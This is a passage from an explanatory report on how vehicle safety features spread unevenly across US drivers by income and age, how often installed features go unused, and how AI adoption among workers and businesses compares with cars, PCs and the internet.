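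Harkey also cites NHTSA's estimate that the standards were worth $881 billion to society in 2019 and cost consumers $38 billion, a ratio of 23 to 1. That ratio is an average over all the standards, including seat belts, so it is little evidence of whether the next feature is worth its cost. A buyer also pays the whole cost up front but shares the benefit with other road users, insurers and later owners.

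### How dearer cars slow the next feature

Both sides agree that expensive new cars keep old ones on the road. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* reports Harkey's warning that Americans will keep vehicles without modern protection. In September 2026 Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, made the same argument against fuel-economy rules, saying they had stopped people buying "newer, safer vehicles". His committee expects looser rules to cut the average price by $1,300.

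For illustration, the turnover model can be run on the assumption that a 1% rise in price cuts new-car sales by 1% and the fleet stays the same size. Cars then have to last 1% longer, or an extra quarter of a year on a 25-year life. A new safety feature that added $500 to a $50,000 car would delay the 95% date of a feature like ESC by a little under three months. A $1,300 price cut would bring that date forward by about seven months. Removing all the equipment linked to federal standards, about 7% of the average 2019 price, would bring it forward by about a year and a half, but the new cars would have no airbags or ESC.

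## Vehicle records linked to drivers: who got safety features first

Registration counts show how many cars have a safety feature, but not who drives them. US studies that match cars to their drivers find fairly consistently that people from poorer areas, the youngest drivers and the oldest drivers tend to have older cars with less safety equipment. Among young drivers in New Jersey, the cars of those from the poorest neighbourhoods were typically five years older than the cars of those from the richest.

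### How researchers match equipment to income

Every modern car has a vehicle identification number (VIN), a 17-character code whose tenth character gives the model year. Decoding software, including a public decoder run by NHTSA, translates the rest into the make, the model and some of the equipment.

The VIN contains nothing about the driver's income, so most researchers use the home address to look up the median household income of the driver's ZIP code or census tract, a smaller area that the Census Bureau defines.

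A VIN often doesn't show whether a car's first buyer paid for optional equipment. Maheshri and colleagues counted a Texas car as having driver assistance if its trim offered the feature at all. They argued that most buyers of such trims take the option, and car dealers told them much the same. Carmakers' records avoid this problem. According to MITRE's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, the latest PARTS study links those records to police crash reports from 16 states.

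### New Jersey's drivers

The most detailed comparison by age and income comes from New Jersey. *Vehicle safety characteristics in vulnerable driver populations* (Metzger et al., 2020) used the state's licensing and crash records from 2010 to 2017. To estimate what everyone on the road was driving, not just those who crashed, it used a method called quasi-induced exposure, which looks at crashes between two or more vehicles in which only one driver was at fault. The other drivers were involved by chance, so they should be a rough cross-section of everyone driving at the time.

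This gave the researchers 983,372 drivers. They decoded each car's VIN to find its model year, type, horsepower, and whether it had ESC and front, side and curtain airbags. They compared four age groups (17–20, 21–24, 25–64, and 65 and over) and five income groups, based on the median income of the driver's census tract.

The youngest and oldest drivers were more likely than middle-aged ones to have older cars, cars without ESC and cars without side airbags. At every age, drivers from richer tracts had newer and safer cars. The median car of a young driver was 11 years old in the lowest-income tracts and 6 years old in the highest.

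Car ages in the poorest and richest tracts overlap a good deal. The middle half of the cars were 6 to 14 years old in the poorest tracts and 3 to 11 in the richest, so about a quarter of young drivers from the poorest tracts had a car no older than the typical car in the richest.

The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reported that, in a study led by one of its researchers, young drivers from high-income areas were 53% more likely to have side airbags than young drivers from low-income areas. For older drivers the difference was 35%. These are ratios, so they don't show how many people lacked side airbags. A 53% difference could mean that about 31% of one group and 20% of the other had them, or about 92% and 60%.

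### Is the income gap real?

Quasi-induced exposure depends on the police assigning fault fairly. If officers blamed poor or Black drivers more readily, the sample of drivers judged not at fault would be skewed. *Unlicensed driving among young drivers in North Carolina*, which uses the same method, reports that officers recorded no contributing action for 32.1% of White and 31.8% of Black drivers aged 16 and 17. That is reassuring about racial bias, but the data cover only one state and the comparison doesn't test for bias by income.

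The method also leaves out cars that brake or swerve well enough to avoid a crash when another driver makes a mistake. If richer drivers have more of these cars, the New Jersey figures slightly understate the gap.

Registrations have neither problem, and Maryland's show the same pattern. Among 7,451 vehicles registered in 150 randomly chosen ZIP codes in 2007, those from the richest fifth of ZIP codes were about twice as likely to come with ESC and side airbags as those from the poorest fifth. Vehicle weight had no clear relation to income. The ESC gap is easy to explain, because in the 2006 model year only Audi, BMW, Infiniti, Mercedes and Porsche fitted ESC as standard on every model. But registrations count a rarely driven second car as much as one driven to work every day.

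Area income is only a rough measure of a driver's own income, because rich and poor households can share a census tract. This kind of error usually shrinks a measured gap, so the gap between rich and poor households is probably wider than the gap between rich and poor areas.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Observed Maintenance, Damage, Technologies, and Adaptations Among Vehicles of Older Drivers* (2018) combines household income data with inspections of the cars of 2,988 drivers aged 65 to 79. About 53% of the cars had at least one of nine advanced technologies, and the number rose with household income but did not vary with age or sex. Underinflated tyres were also more common among drivers with the lowest incomes (15.5%, against 6.8% overall).

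The sample was not typical of older Americans, as a third of the households earned $100,000 or more and nearly 90% of the drivers were White. The nine technologies included voice control and navigation, so the count covers comfort features as well as safety features. Still, the income pattern appears in data on households as well as neighbourhoods, so it doesn't seem to result only from using neighbourhood data.

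### The people most at risk wait longest

Crash risk is highest among newly licensed drivers, and the rate of crash deaths is highest among older drivers, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. In New Jersey, both groups drove worse-equipped cars. *Changing vehicles to reduce older driver fatalities* compares drivers aged 70 and over with drivers aged 35 to 54 in Florida crashes from 2014 to 2018. There too, those aged 70 and over more often drove older, lighter cars without standard ESC or head-protecting side airbags.

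Money is only part of the reason older drivers tend to have older cars. Cox and Cicchino (2022), in *Older driver vehicle preferences and perceptions of safety*, surveyed a national sample of drivers for the IIHS. Among those aged 70 to 79, 58% said they usually keep a car for seven years or more, compared with 32% of those aged 35 to 54. Older drivers were also less likely to insist on safety technology when they bought a car, and some saw no reason to replace an old car with few miles on it. But among drivers over 70, income was strongly associated with the age of the car, so the explanations based on money and preference overlap.

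Older drivers may also have the most to gain. The IIHS's *Rearview cameras reduce police-reported backing crashes* (2016) reports that cameras cut police-reported backing crashes by 16% on average and that drivers aged 70 and over appeared to benefit most. The difference between age groups was large and appeared in six of the seven camera and sensor systems examined, but it was not statistically significant.

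Death rates by race can't show who lacked which equipment, because seat-belt use, alcohol, rural roads and miles driven all affect them. Chavez Orellana, Witcher and Perez (2024), in *Motor vehicle traffic fatalities by race and ethnicity (2010–2021)*, calculated 17.2 driver deaths per 100,000 people a year among American Indians and Alaska Natives, 7.7 among Black Americans, 7.1 among White Americans and 4.9 among Hispanic Americans.

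*Understanding Motor Vehicle Crash Disparities Across Driver Demographics* (Noyola, 2025), a Virginia Tech doctoral dissertation, uses a design better suited to that question. Noyola used public vehicle information to identify which cars in New Jersey police reports had rear cameras, then tested whether camera access and the odds of a backing crash differed by drivers' race and ZIP-code income. Because the method needs no data from carmakers or insurers, other researchers could repeat it for other features.

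### What an older car costs its occupants

A five-year difference in car age matters only if older cars protect people less. In *Do older vehicles affect occupants of all ages equally?*, Ji, Gao and colleagues (2026) analysed 899,273 people in a national sample of police-reported crashes from 2016 to 2024. The share who died or had a suspected serious injury was 0.72% in cars up to four years old and 2.15% in cars aged 20 years or more.

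Some of that difference comes from how and where people use old cars. Occupants of the oldest vehicles were less likely to wear seat belts and more likely to crash on rural roads. After adjusting for these and other factors, Ji and colleagues estimated the odds of death or serious injury relative to the newest cars:

| Age of car | Odds relative to cars aged 0–4 years |
|---|---|
| 5–9 years | 1.14 |
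| 10–14 years | 1.50 |
| 15–19 years | 1.94 |
| 20 years or more | 2.34 |

The median car of New Jersey's young drivers is 6 years old in the richest tracts and 11 in the poorest, and these ages fall in the top two rows. Dividing 1.50 by 1.14 suggests that, because of the car alone, the typical young driver from the poorest tracts has about 30% higher odds of serious injury in a crash than the typical one from the richest.

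That figure probably overstates the car's own effect, since people who drive old cars may also drive differently. When Ji and colleagues added the driver's age, sex, drinking and speeding to the model, the odds for the oldest cars fell from 2.34 to 2.17. But the figure covers only people already in a crash, so it misses the crashes that ESC or AEB would have prevented.

For children and teenagers up to 17, the odds were 2.80 times as high in the oldest cars as in the newest, compared with 1.99 times for people aged 65 and over. The older group still had the higher risk in cars of every age. The oldest cars added about 1.1 percentage points to the older group's risk and about 0.8 to the younger group's, but this difference was not statistically significant.

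### Turning the age gap into a lag

Suppose every new car has a feature from a certain year and no earlier car has it. A group of drivers then reaches 50% when the rule is as old as the group's median car. The same reasoning works for the newest quarter and the oldest quarter, so Metzger's figures for young drivers give three comparisons:

| Share of the group's cars with the feature | Richest tracts | Poorest tracts | Extra wait |
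|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 years | 6 years | 3 years |
| 50% | 6 years | 11 years | 5 years |
| 75% | 11 years | 14 years | 3 years |

The poorer group is therefore three to five years behind, depending on the threshold. The calculation assumes that the mix of car ages in each group stays as it was in 2010–2017, nobody adds the feature to an old car, and the two groups' cars differ only in age. American cars have become older since then, so both groups probably wait longer now.

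The assumption that cars differ only in age fails for optional features such as automatic emergency braking (AEB), which was an option on many models for years. In the PARTS data, AEB's yearly shares of new vehicles from 2015 to 2023 add up to about 4.6 model years of fully equipped cars. For the fleet as a whole, that is roughly equivalent to fitting AEB to every new car from 2019 on.

If both groups of young drivers had a proportionate share of the early AEB cars, half of the richer group's cars would have AEB in about 2025 and half of the poorer group's in about 2030. But the early systems were concentrated on higher trims. In the extreme case, the poorer group would have none of the early cars and would reach half only as the 2023 models aged, in about 2034, nine years after the richer group. The actual gap is presumably between five and nine years.

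This calculation only works for durable goods that pass from richer owners to poorer ones, so it doesn't apply to AI services, where use differs between rich and poor for other reasons.

### Mandates give the gap an end date

A mandated safety feature takes time to reach poorer people, because most of them don't buy new cars. Used vehicles account for most passenger vehicle sales in the United States, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026). A mandate changes what is on the used market five or ten years after it takes effect.

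In the simple case above, a mandate at first creates a gap. Six years after the rule, 50% of the richer group's cars and 25% of the poorer group's have the feature. After 11 years, the figures are 75% and 50%. The gap then closes as the last cars without the feature leave the road.

Frontal airbags suggest that the gap between poorer and richer owners does close. By Kahane's count, 95% of passenger cars on the road had frontal airbags in 2012. Even if every car without them had belonged to the poorest fifth of owners, and each fifth owned the same number of cars, three-quarters of the poorest fifth's cars would still have had them. The real gap must have been much smaller than 25 points, because some of the cars without airbags belonged to collectors and people who just liked their old car.

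The gap in safety equipment between richer and poorer drivers can last for years. The mandate for electronic stability control took full effect in September 2011, but poorer drivers in New Jersey were still in less well-equipped cars in Metzger's data, which run to 2017. The Maryland figures come from 2007, before the phase-in began, but they use different measures, so comparing them with the New Jersey data can't show whether the gap had started to narrow. A better test would make the same income comparison in one state before a rule, after it, and again 15 years later.

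Without a mandate, or a pledge that works like one, the gap may never close. If carmakers never fit a feature to their cheapest models, used versions of those models won't have it either. The Center for Auto Safety (2021), a US consumer group, told the Department of Transportation that safety features sold in premium packages "inherently discriminate against people with lower incomes", and that the best way to make people safer is to quickly make effective technology standard equipment. Its argument was partly a call for evidence, since it also asked the department to collect data on who benefits.

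The case for mandates is strongest for features that would otherwise stay on expensive trims. It is weaker for a feature that is about to become standard anyway, because a rule then gets it into used cars sooner only by as much as it gets it into new cars sooner. A rule that raises new-car prices also keeps old cars on the road a little longer, which hurts the people it is supposed to help.

Buyers can get safety features sooner by choosing used cars that already have them. Carmakers fitted ESC and side airbags to some models years before any rule required them, and those cars are now old enough to be cheap. In 2020, Metzger pointed out that some used cars with key safety features cost less than $7,000. Because two cars of the same age and price can differ a lot in safety equipment, better information would help some poorer drivers sooner than a new rule would.

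### Protection for people who don't own the feature

The lag calculation counts a feature's benefits only for the person whose car has it. This is nearly right for side airbags but wrong for automatic emergency braking (AEB), which also protects the driver of the car in front, and for rear cameras, which protect people standing behind the car.

Findings by Maheshri and colleagues can be used to estimate how much of this benefit reaches other people. They linked their Texas registrations from 2010 to 2018 to police crash reports and compared versions of the same models with and without driver assistance. Driver assistance cut single-vehicle crashes by 14% and crashes involving other vehicles by 11%.

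At the end of the period, about 85% of registered vehicles in Texas still had no driver assistance. If the other vehicle in a two-car crash is drawn at random from the fleet, every 100 crashes that the technology prevents spare 100 drivers who have it and about 85 who don't. By that count, people without the feature got almost half of the benefit in two-car crashes without paying for it. Poorer drivers would be overrepresented among those 85 because they tend to have older cars.

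The results for deaths are much less comforting. Driver assistance cut fatal single-vehicle crashes by about a third, but almost all of this benefit goes to people in the equipped car, for example when a lane departure warning wakes a drowsy driver. The estimated effect on fatal crashes between vehicles was close to zero but very uncertain, ranging from a 22% reduction to a 28% increase. Maheshri and colleagues suggest that the technology is better at keeping a car from hitting others than at keeping it from being hit.

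The spillover seems to be real for ordinary collisions, but there is little evidence yet that it saves many lives. It may grow as more cars have AEB, particularly AEB that detects pedestrians, some of whom don't own a car, but it doesn't help a driver whose old car runs off an empty road at night.

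## Observation on the road: installed features that go unused

Registration records and vehicle identification numbers show what equipment a car has, but not whether anyone uses it. To measure the share of equipment in use, researchers count users at the roadside or check the settings of cars that owners bring in for service. The widest gap they found between installation and use was for seat belts, which most Americans did not wear for two decades after every new car had them.

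### How observers count seat belts

Federal law has required seat belts in new passenger vehicles since 1968, according to *The massive safety effects of vehicle regulations*, an article by the consumer group Public Citizen. At first, use fell as belts spread. A federal survey from the late 1970s, reported by Automotive Fleet, put use at about 20%, down from 25% three years earlier. Use was higher in 1974 and 1975 models, which had an interlock that stopped the car from starting until the belts were buckled. Many owners disconnected it, and Congress scrapped the system.

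Observers in 19 cities recorded even lower use a few years later. Perkins, Cynecki and Goryl (1984) reported in *Restraint System Usage in the Traffic Population* that only 14.0% of 146,305 drivers observed at traffic signals between November 1982 and December 1983 wore a belt. Among passengers observed at shopping malls, 10.5% of adults and 7.0% of teenagers wore one.

Child seats were more common, with 60.4% of infants riding in one, but parents often fitted them wrongly. Of the toddler seats that needed both a seat belt and a tether strap, only 15.3% appeared to be installed correctly.

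NHTSA now surveys seat belt use nationwide each June. Trained observers watch randomly chosen stretches of road from the roadside or, on expressways, from vehicles moving with traffic. They count a driver or front passenger as belted if a shoulder belt appears to cross the front of the body, and they don't stop cars or ask questions. In 2025 they observed 143,212 people at 1,624 sites. NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026) reports front-seat belt use of 91.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 89.2% to 93.0%.

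| Year | Front-seat belt use | Where observers counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1982–83 | 14% (drivers only) | 19 cities |
| 1994 | 58% | First national survey |
| 2004 | 80% | National survey |
| 2012 | 86% | National survey |
| 2016 | 90% | National survey |
| 2025 | 91% | National survey |

The survey covers only daylight hours and takes place right after Click It or Ticket, a national seat belt campaign, so belt use may be lower at night or in winter. Belt use is also lower in the rear seat, where NHTSA found 73% of passengers belted in 2014, compared with 87% in front.

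### What laws and enforcement did

Nearly every car already had belts by 1983, so the rise in belt use since then came from a change in behaviour. New York passed the first state law requiring adults to wear belts in 1984. Front-seat use there rose from 16% to 57% after the law took effect, then slipped, but stayed about three times as high as before. Replacing old cars with new ones raises the share of cars that have a feature by at most five or six percentage points a year, so a gain as large as the one New York made in months would take seven years or more.

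Other states followed quickly. The CDC, the US public health agency, cited surveys in New York, Michigan and Nebraska that suggested belt laws raise belt use at first. By then 23 states and the District of Columbia had passed one, but only 11 states enforced theirs with fines. According to *The National Occupant Protection Use Survey*, by Polson, Werth and Enriquez, 47 states had some kind of belt law when the national survey began in 1994.

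Some states have primary seat belt laws, which let police stop a car just because someone in it is unbelted, while others have secondary laws, which let police write a ticket for it only after stopping the car for something else. In 2013, seat belt use was 91% in primary-law states and 80% in the other states. By 2025, the figures were 91.9% and 88.7%.

That comparison is weaker evidence than New York's before-and-after figures, because states choose their own laws, and a state where most people already wear belts may find it easier to pass a strict law. The gap has narrowed, mostly because belt use rose in the states with weaker laws. In the primary-law states, belt use barely changed in 12 years, which suggests that nearly everyone who would buckle up because of the law already does.

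People who still don't wear seat belts are unusually likely to die on the road. In 2024, 39.7% of front-seat occupants killed in daytime crashes were unbelted, compared with about 9% of the people observed that June. NHTSA estimates that a lap and shoulder belt cuts a front-seat car occupant's risk of death by 45%, so if belted and unbelted people crashed equally often and equally severely, about 15% of the dead would have been unbelted. Non-users therefore probably have more crashes, or more severe ones, than belt users. A forecast that assumed they had an average crash risk would understate how many deaths non-use causes.

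### Drivers who switch the warnings off

Driver assistance can also go unused, because many cars let the driver turn it off. Researchers at the IIHS have checked the settings of cars at dealers' service centres, before the owners could be asked about them or change them. *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies* (Reagan, Cicchino et al., 2018) found that lane systems were switched on in only 51% of 983 vehicles from nine manufacturers observed in 2016. These systems warn a driver who drifts out of the lane, steer the car back, or both. Other crash avoidance systems were on in at least 90% of cars.

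Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024), in *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, repeated the exercise in 2023 with 2,384 vehicles at ten dealers around Washington, DC. This time 87% had the lane system on. The share that drivers had switched off varied widely by maker.

| Maker | Vehicles observed | Main lane alert, besides a visual one | Lane system switched off |
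|---|---|---|---|
| Mazda | 718 | Driver's choice of sound or vibration | 1% |
| Volvo | 724 | Steering-wheel vibration | 7% |
| Ford | 325 | Steering-wheel vibration | 22% |
| Honda | 374 | Steering-wheel vibration, then sound | 25% |
| Hyundai | 202 | Sound | 37% |
| Kia | 41 | Sound | 44% |

The overall rise from 51% to 87% overstates the change, because Mazda and Volvo made up 60% of the 2023 sample. With the six makers weighted equally, about 77% of the systems were on. Use rose at Ford, Honda and Volvo between the two studies, so some of the improvement is real.

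The two makers that relied on sound had the highest share of systems switched off. Six makers are too few to separate the effect of the alert from other differences between their cars, but in a field study that Cox and colleagues cite, drivers who could choose their warning also preferred a vibrating seat to a beep by nine to one. A lane alert can trigger many times on a normal drive, often when the driver has simply changed lanes without signalling.

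Designers can also make a system harder to turn off. In the 2016 study, turning off the Volvo XC90's lane system took several steps through a menu, and 86% of these systems were on, according to IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017). In 2023, systems controlled through a menu were 15% more likely to be on than systems controlled by a button, after Cox and colleagues adjusted for the maker, the car's age and other factors.

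Factory settings seem to matter too. Only 14% of cars with an audible speeding alert had it on, while 70% of cars with any speed warning had at least the visual one on. Most Mazdas displayed the speed limit with the warning off, the factory setting listed in the owner's manual for one 2017 model. Many of those drivers may never have changed the setting.

Far fewer drivers turn off automatic emergency braking (AEB). It was on in 93% of the 293 cars that let drivers keep it off, and many newer cars either turn it back on at every start or don't let drivers disable it.

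These checks show whether a system was on during one dealer visit, in an area richer and more urban than most of the country, but not whether drivers respond to its warnings. IIHS's *Lane departure warning, blind spot detection help drivers avoid trouble* reports that lane departure warning cut relevant crashes by 11%, less than earlier studies had found. Jessica Cicchino of the IIHS estimates that the results would have matched those studies if drivers had always kept the system on. But 34% of the drivers in 631 lane-drift crashes the institute examined were physically incapacitated, and a warning may do little for someone who has passed out.

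### Antilock brakes worked on the test track

On test tracks, ABS let drivers stop faster on many surfaces while still steering, so brake experts expected fewer and milder crashes. It fell short of those expectations in its early years, even though drivers don't have to switch it on and it makes no sound until they brake hard.

With antilock brakes (ABS), fatal crashes between vehicles on wet roads fell by 24%, but fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road rose by 28%, according to an evaluation by Kahane that Mazzae, Barickman and colleagues (1999) summarise in *Driver Crash Avoidance Behavior with ABS in an Intersection Incursion Scenario*. NHTSA estimated in its preliminary evaluation that the two effects roughly cancelled out. In *Fatal crashes of passenger vehicles before and after adding antilock braking systems*, Farmer, Lund and colleagues (1997) compared the last model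 year without ABS to the first with it, for models that had otherwise changed little, and found similar overall fatal crash rates.

Researchers offered several explanations. Drivers might use ABS wrongly, react badly when it activates, or take more risks because they trust it. Another theory was that ABS made panic steering effective. Locked front wheels slide straight ahead no matter how far the driver turns the steering wheel. With ABS the car follows the steering, so a driver who swerves to miss another car may go off the road instead.

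Mazzae and colleagues tested the steering theory on 245 ordinary drivers, who thought they were in a study of normal driving. As each driver approached a mock intersection, a foam replica of a car slid six feet into the lane. Many drivers both braked and steered, sometimes too sharply, but few left the road, and ABS significantly reduced collisions on wet pavement. The experiment doesn't rule out the theory, because drivers went no faster than about 45 mph and real run-off-road crashes often involve curves, alcohol or drowsiness.

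Studies disagree about whether drivers take more risks when their cars have safety features. NHTSA measured speeds on real roads and found no sign that drivers with ABS drove faster, and a further NHTSA study agreed. But a 2006 study by Clifford Winston, Vikram Maheshri and Fred Mannering found that drivers' behaviour offset some of the benefit of airbags and ABS. A later NHTSA evaluation credited ABS with cutting cars' overall crash involvement by 6%, but still found more run-off-road crashes. Trailer/Body Builders' *ABS Doesn’t Reduce Fatalities, NHTSA Report Says* quotes the agency as still "unable to provide a convincing explanation".

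By 2010 ABS was available on 88% of registered vehicles. Multiplying that share by the test-track gains would have badly overestimated the lives saved.

### Measuring driver assistance as people use it

Maheshri and colleagues designed their Texas study to avoid that error. The study corrects for who buys driver assistance, and its estimate already reflects how drivers use the technology, including switching it off or texting because they trust it.

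To correct for differences between buyers, the study compares trims of the same model, such as the Acura MDX. It tests whether crashes of top-trim cars fell, relative to lower trims from the same model year, once the technology arrived. This comparison removes the effect of anything that always distinguishes top-trim buyers and anything that affects every MDX from one model year.

The method would still fail if safer drivers moved to the top trim just when it got driver assistance. Maheshri and colleagues checked the characteristics of more than 200,000 vehicle owners and found mostly changes of less than 5%. They also found that early and late buyers of equipped cars had roughly parallel crash rates before they bought them. They also ruled out a fall in mileage of more than 4%, so less driving could not account for the full 11% to 14% drop in crashes.

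The result is more encouraging than the early record of ABS. The benefit also grew after the first model year in which a trim had driver assistance, perhaps because carmakers improved the systems or drivers learned to use them. The estimates for each year come from different drivers, so they don't distinguish between these explanations.

The effect on total deaths was small because few cars had the technology. Maheshri and colleagues estimate that its spread cut road deaths in Texas by 1.9% between 2010 and 2018, while heavier vehicles raised them by 6.4%.

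### What drivers of used cars understand

About 70% of passenger vehicles sold in the United States are used, so most buyers get driver assistance second-hand. In May 2026, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety published a survey of 1,177 new-car buyers and 1,090 used-car buyers. It focused on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and lane centering, which steers continuously.

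Sellers told used-car buyers less about adaptive cruise control than they told new-car buyers. Among buyers whose cars had the feature, 52% of used-car buyers and 66% of new-car buyers said the seller had mentioned it. Only 6% of used-car buyers and 12% of new-car buyers learned from the seller when it might not work as expected. Used-car buyers were also slightly more likely to be unsure whether their car had it (12% against 8%).

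Yet used-car and new-car buyers understood the systems about equally well, correctly answering 65.1% and 64.7% of true-or-false questions about adaptive cruise control. Guessing would give about 50%, so if people guessed whenever they didn't know, both groups knew only about 30% of the answers. New-car buyers were still a little more confident.

The survey probably understates drivers' ignorance of these systems. Its respondents were paid volunteers recruited online, and only people who said they had recently driven a car with one of the systems qualified, which excluded owners who didn't know their car had one.

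Drivers who understand a feature poorly may still use it just as much. Cox and colleagues expected to find lane systems turned on more often in cars that owners had bought new, but the systems were on in 89% of used cars and 87% of cars bought new, a difference that was not statistically significant after adjustment. Some used-car owners may have kept the previous owner's settings.

### Which features lose most

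Features that act automatically and silently, such as airbags and ESC, are used in almost every car that has them. The same is true of ABS, but its history shows that full use doesn't guarantee the expected benefit.

Drivers are more likely to switch off features that annoy them, but better design can bring some users back. The share of lane-departure systems that drivers had switched off fell from 49% to 13% in seven years, helped by gentler alerts, steering that corrects the car, and controls that moved from buttons to menus.

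Features that need an action on every trip go unused most. Seat belt use took 48 years from the federal requirement to reach 90%, and has since levelled off at 91% or 92%. By comparison, the Highway Loss Data Institute projected that driver airbags would take 32 years from first sale to reach 95% of registered vehicles. Adaptive cruise control also has to be turned on, and only about 40% of the owners in the AAA Foundation's survey said they used it on most drives. People can likewise have an AI tool without using it. But it took laws to get most Americans to wear the belts they already had, and no law requires anyone to use cruise control.

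## Surveys, usage records and robotaxi counts: how AI is spreading

The spread of artificial intelligence (AI) can be tracked through much the same stages as that of a car feature: access to a tool, any use of it, regular use, and the share of work people do with it. About half of American workers have reached the first two stages, but AI helps with only about 6% of working hours.

The figures come from two surveys. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on employees from a panel that the polling company recruits by random sampling. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey adults aged 18 to 64 online every quarter about generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code. *Does generative AI save time at work?*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives their results up to spring 2026.

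| Step | Measure among US workers | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Say their employer has brought in AI | 49% (August 2026) |
| Any use | Use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% (August 2026) |
| Regular use | Use it at least a few times a week | 32% (August 2026) |
| Regular use | Use it daily | 16% (August 2026) |
| Share of work | Work hours in which generative AI helps | 6.3% (spring 2026) |

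More workers use AI than say their employer has introduced it, whereas drivers can't use a built-in feature that their car lacks. The North State Journal's *How Americans use AI at work, according to new Gallup poll* (2026) describes a 70-year-old Home Depot employee who uses an AI assistant on his own phone about once an hour to answer customers' questions. Anyone with a phone can open a free chatbot, so true access is much wider than 49%.

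### Just over three years to half of workers

Gallup has asked the same question since 2023. The table combines its current figures with earlier ones from the North State Journal and from two articles by Gallup's Andy Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises* and *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*. The 11% for 2023 comes from *After the ChatGPT Moment*, a 2025 review by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI.

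| Survey | At least a few times a year | At least a few times a week | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21% | 11% | – |
| Spring 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% |
| August 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| Late 2025 | 46% | about 25% | 12% |
| February 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

AI reached half of American employees, on the loosest definition of use, three years and three months after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Weekly or daily use has not yet reached half. Airbags took eight years to reach half of new cars and 16 to reach half of the cars on the road.

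AI's big lead over the airbag comes mostly from its first two or three years. Between August 2025 and August 2026, the ratio of AI users to non-users, the Fisher-Pry measure, grew by a factor of about 1.4 for any use, 1.6 for weekly use and 1.7 for daily use. The same ratio for airbags in cars on the road grew by a factor of about 1.3 a year in the late 1990s, even though people had to replace their cars to get them. The AI growth factors are thin evidence because they come from one year of rounded survey figures.

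The share of AI users who use it daily rose from 20% in spring 2025 to 30% in August 2026, so people are using AI more often, as well as in greater numbers.

### Why surveys of businesses disagree

Surveys of workers agree surprisingly well on how many use AI. In March 2026 the Census Bureau asked workers whether they had used AI for any of 11 tasks, such as searching for information or writing messages, and 55% had. Of those, 24% had used it every day in the previous week and another 46% on at least one day, according to Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026). That means 13% of all workers used AI daily and 39% used it at least once that week. Gallup's daily figure for February was also 13%, and Bick, Blandin and Deming put weekly use at work at 39.2% that spring.

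Surveys of businesses give anything from a quarter to nearly nine in ten:

| Source | Who is in the sample | What counts | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses with employees | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 25% (late 2026) |
| Ramp, a corporate card company | Its customers | Paying an AI company | Over half (September 2026) |
| Academic and central bank economists | Executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | The firm actively uses AI | 69% (early 2026) |
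| McKinsey, a consultancy | 1,719 participants in its own survey | Regular use in at least one business function | 89% (mid-2026) |

The Census figure is the best guide to the typical American business. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, takes it from a Goldman Sachs tracker and adds that 28.2% of businesses expect to use AI within six months. The share businesses had forecast six months earlier was 2.3 points too low.

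But most businesses are tiny, and most workers are employed by larger ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Around the same time, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) estimated that about 41% of workers used generative AI at work. Weighting by employment therefore closes about 60% of the gap between the firm and worker figures. Some of the remaining gap must come from workers like the Home Depot employee, whose AI use may be unknown to the manager who fills in the survey.

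Gallup's 49% is the share of US employees who say their organization has begun integrating AI, though Gallup describes it as the share of organizations that have. A company with 10,000 staff therefore gets as much weight as a thousand companies with ten.

Question wording affects survey estimates as much as weighting does. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The bureau then asked about AI use in "any of its business functions", and the share jumped to about 18%. The new wording added more percentage points than the previous two years of adoption, so joining the two series would show a boom in late 2025 that didn't happen.

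The question changed again in October 2026, when an executive order made the Census Bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, points out that the form still explains the old name, so the change may not matter much. The 25% figure probably comes from the new form.

The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that Ramp's index misses free tools and AI built into other software, which lowers its figure. Epoch AI suspects that Ramp's customers are early adopters, which would raise it. McKinsey's sample leans towards senior people and large companies, and at least 654 of its respondents were top executives. All four numbers could be accurate for what they measure, but only the Census figure describes American businesses in general.

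### The comparison with the personal computer

The claim that AI is spreading unusually fast rests largely on the first wave of Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey. In August 2024, 39.4% of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. About 28% of workers used it on the job, including 24.1% who had done so in the past week and 10.9% who did so daily. The economists estimated that it assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of all work hours.

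Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, measure each technology's adoption from its first mass-market product: ChatGPT in 2022 for generative AI, the IBM PC in 1981 for personal computers, and the opening to commercial traffic in 1995 for the internet. Nearly 40% of adults used generative AI after about two years, compared with about 20% for the internet after two years and about 20% for PCs after three. At work, generative AI's adoption rate was only about the same as the PC's.

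Narayanan and Kapoor object that this comparison ignores how much people use a technology and what it costs them. An IBM PC cost over $1,500 in 1981, so buyers presumably meant to use it for hours a day. ChatGPT was free, and someone who tried it twice counts as an adopter. They think AI adoption could even turn out slower than PC adoption, depending on the measure.

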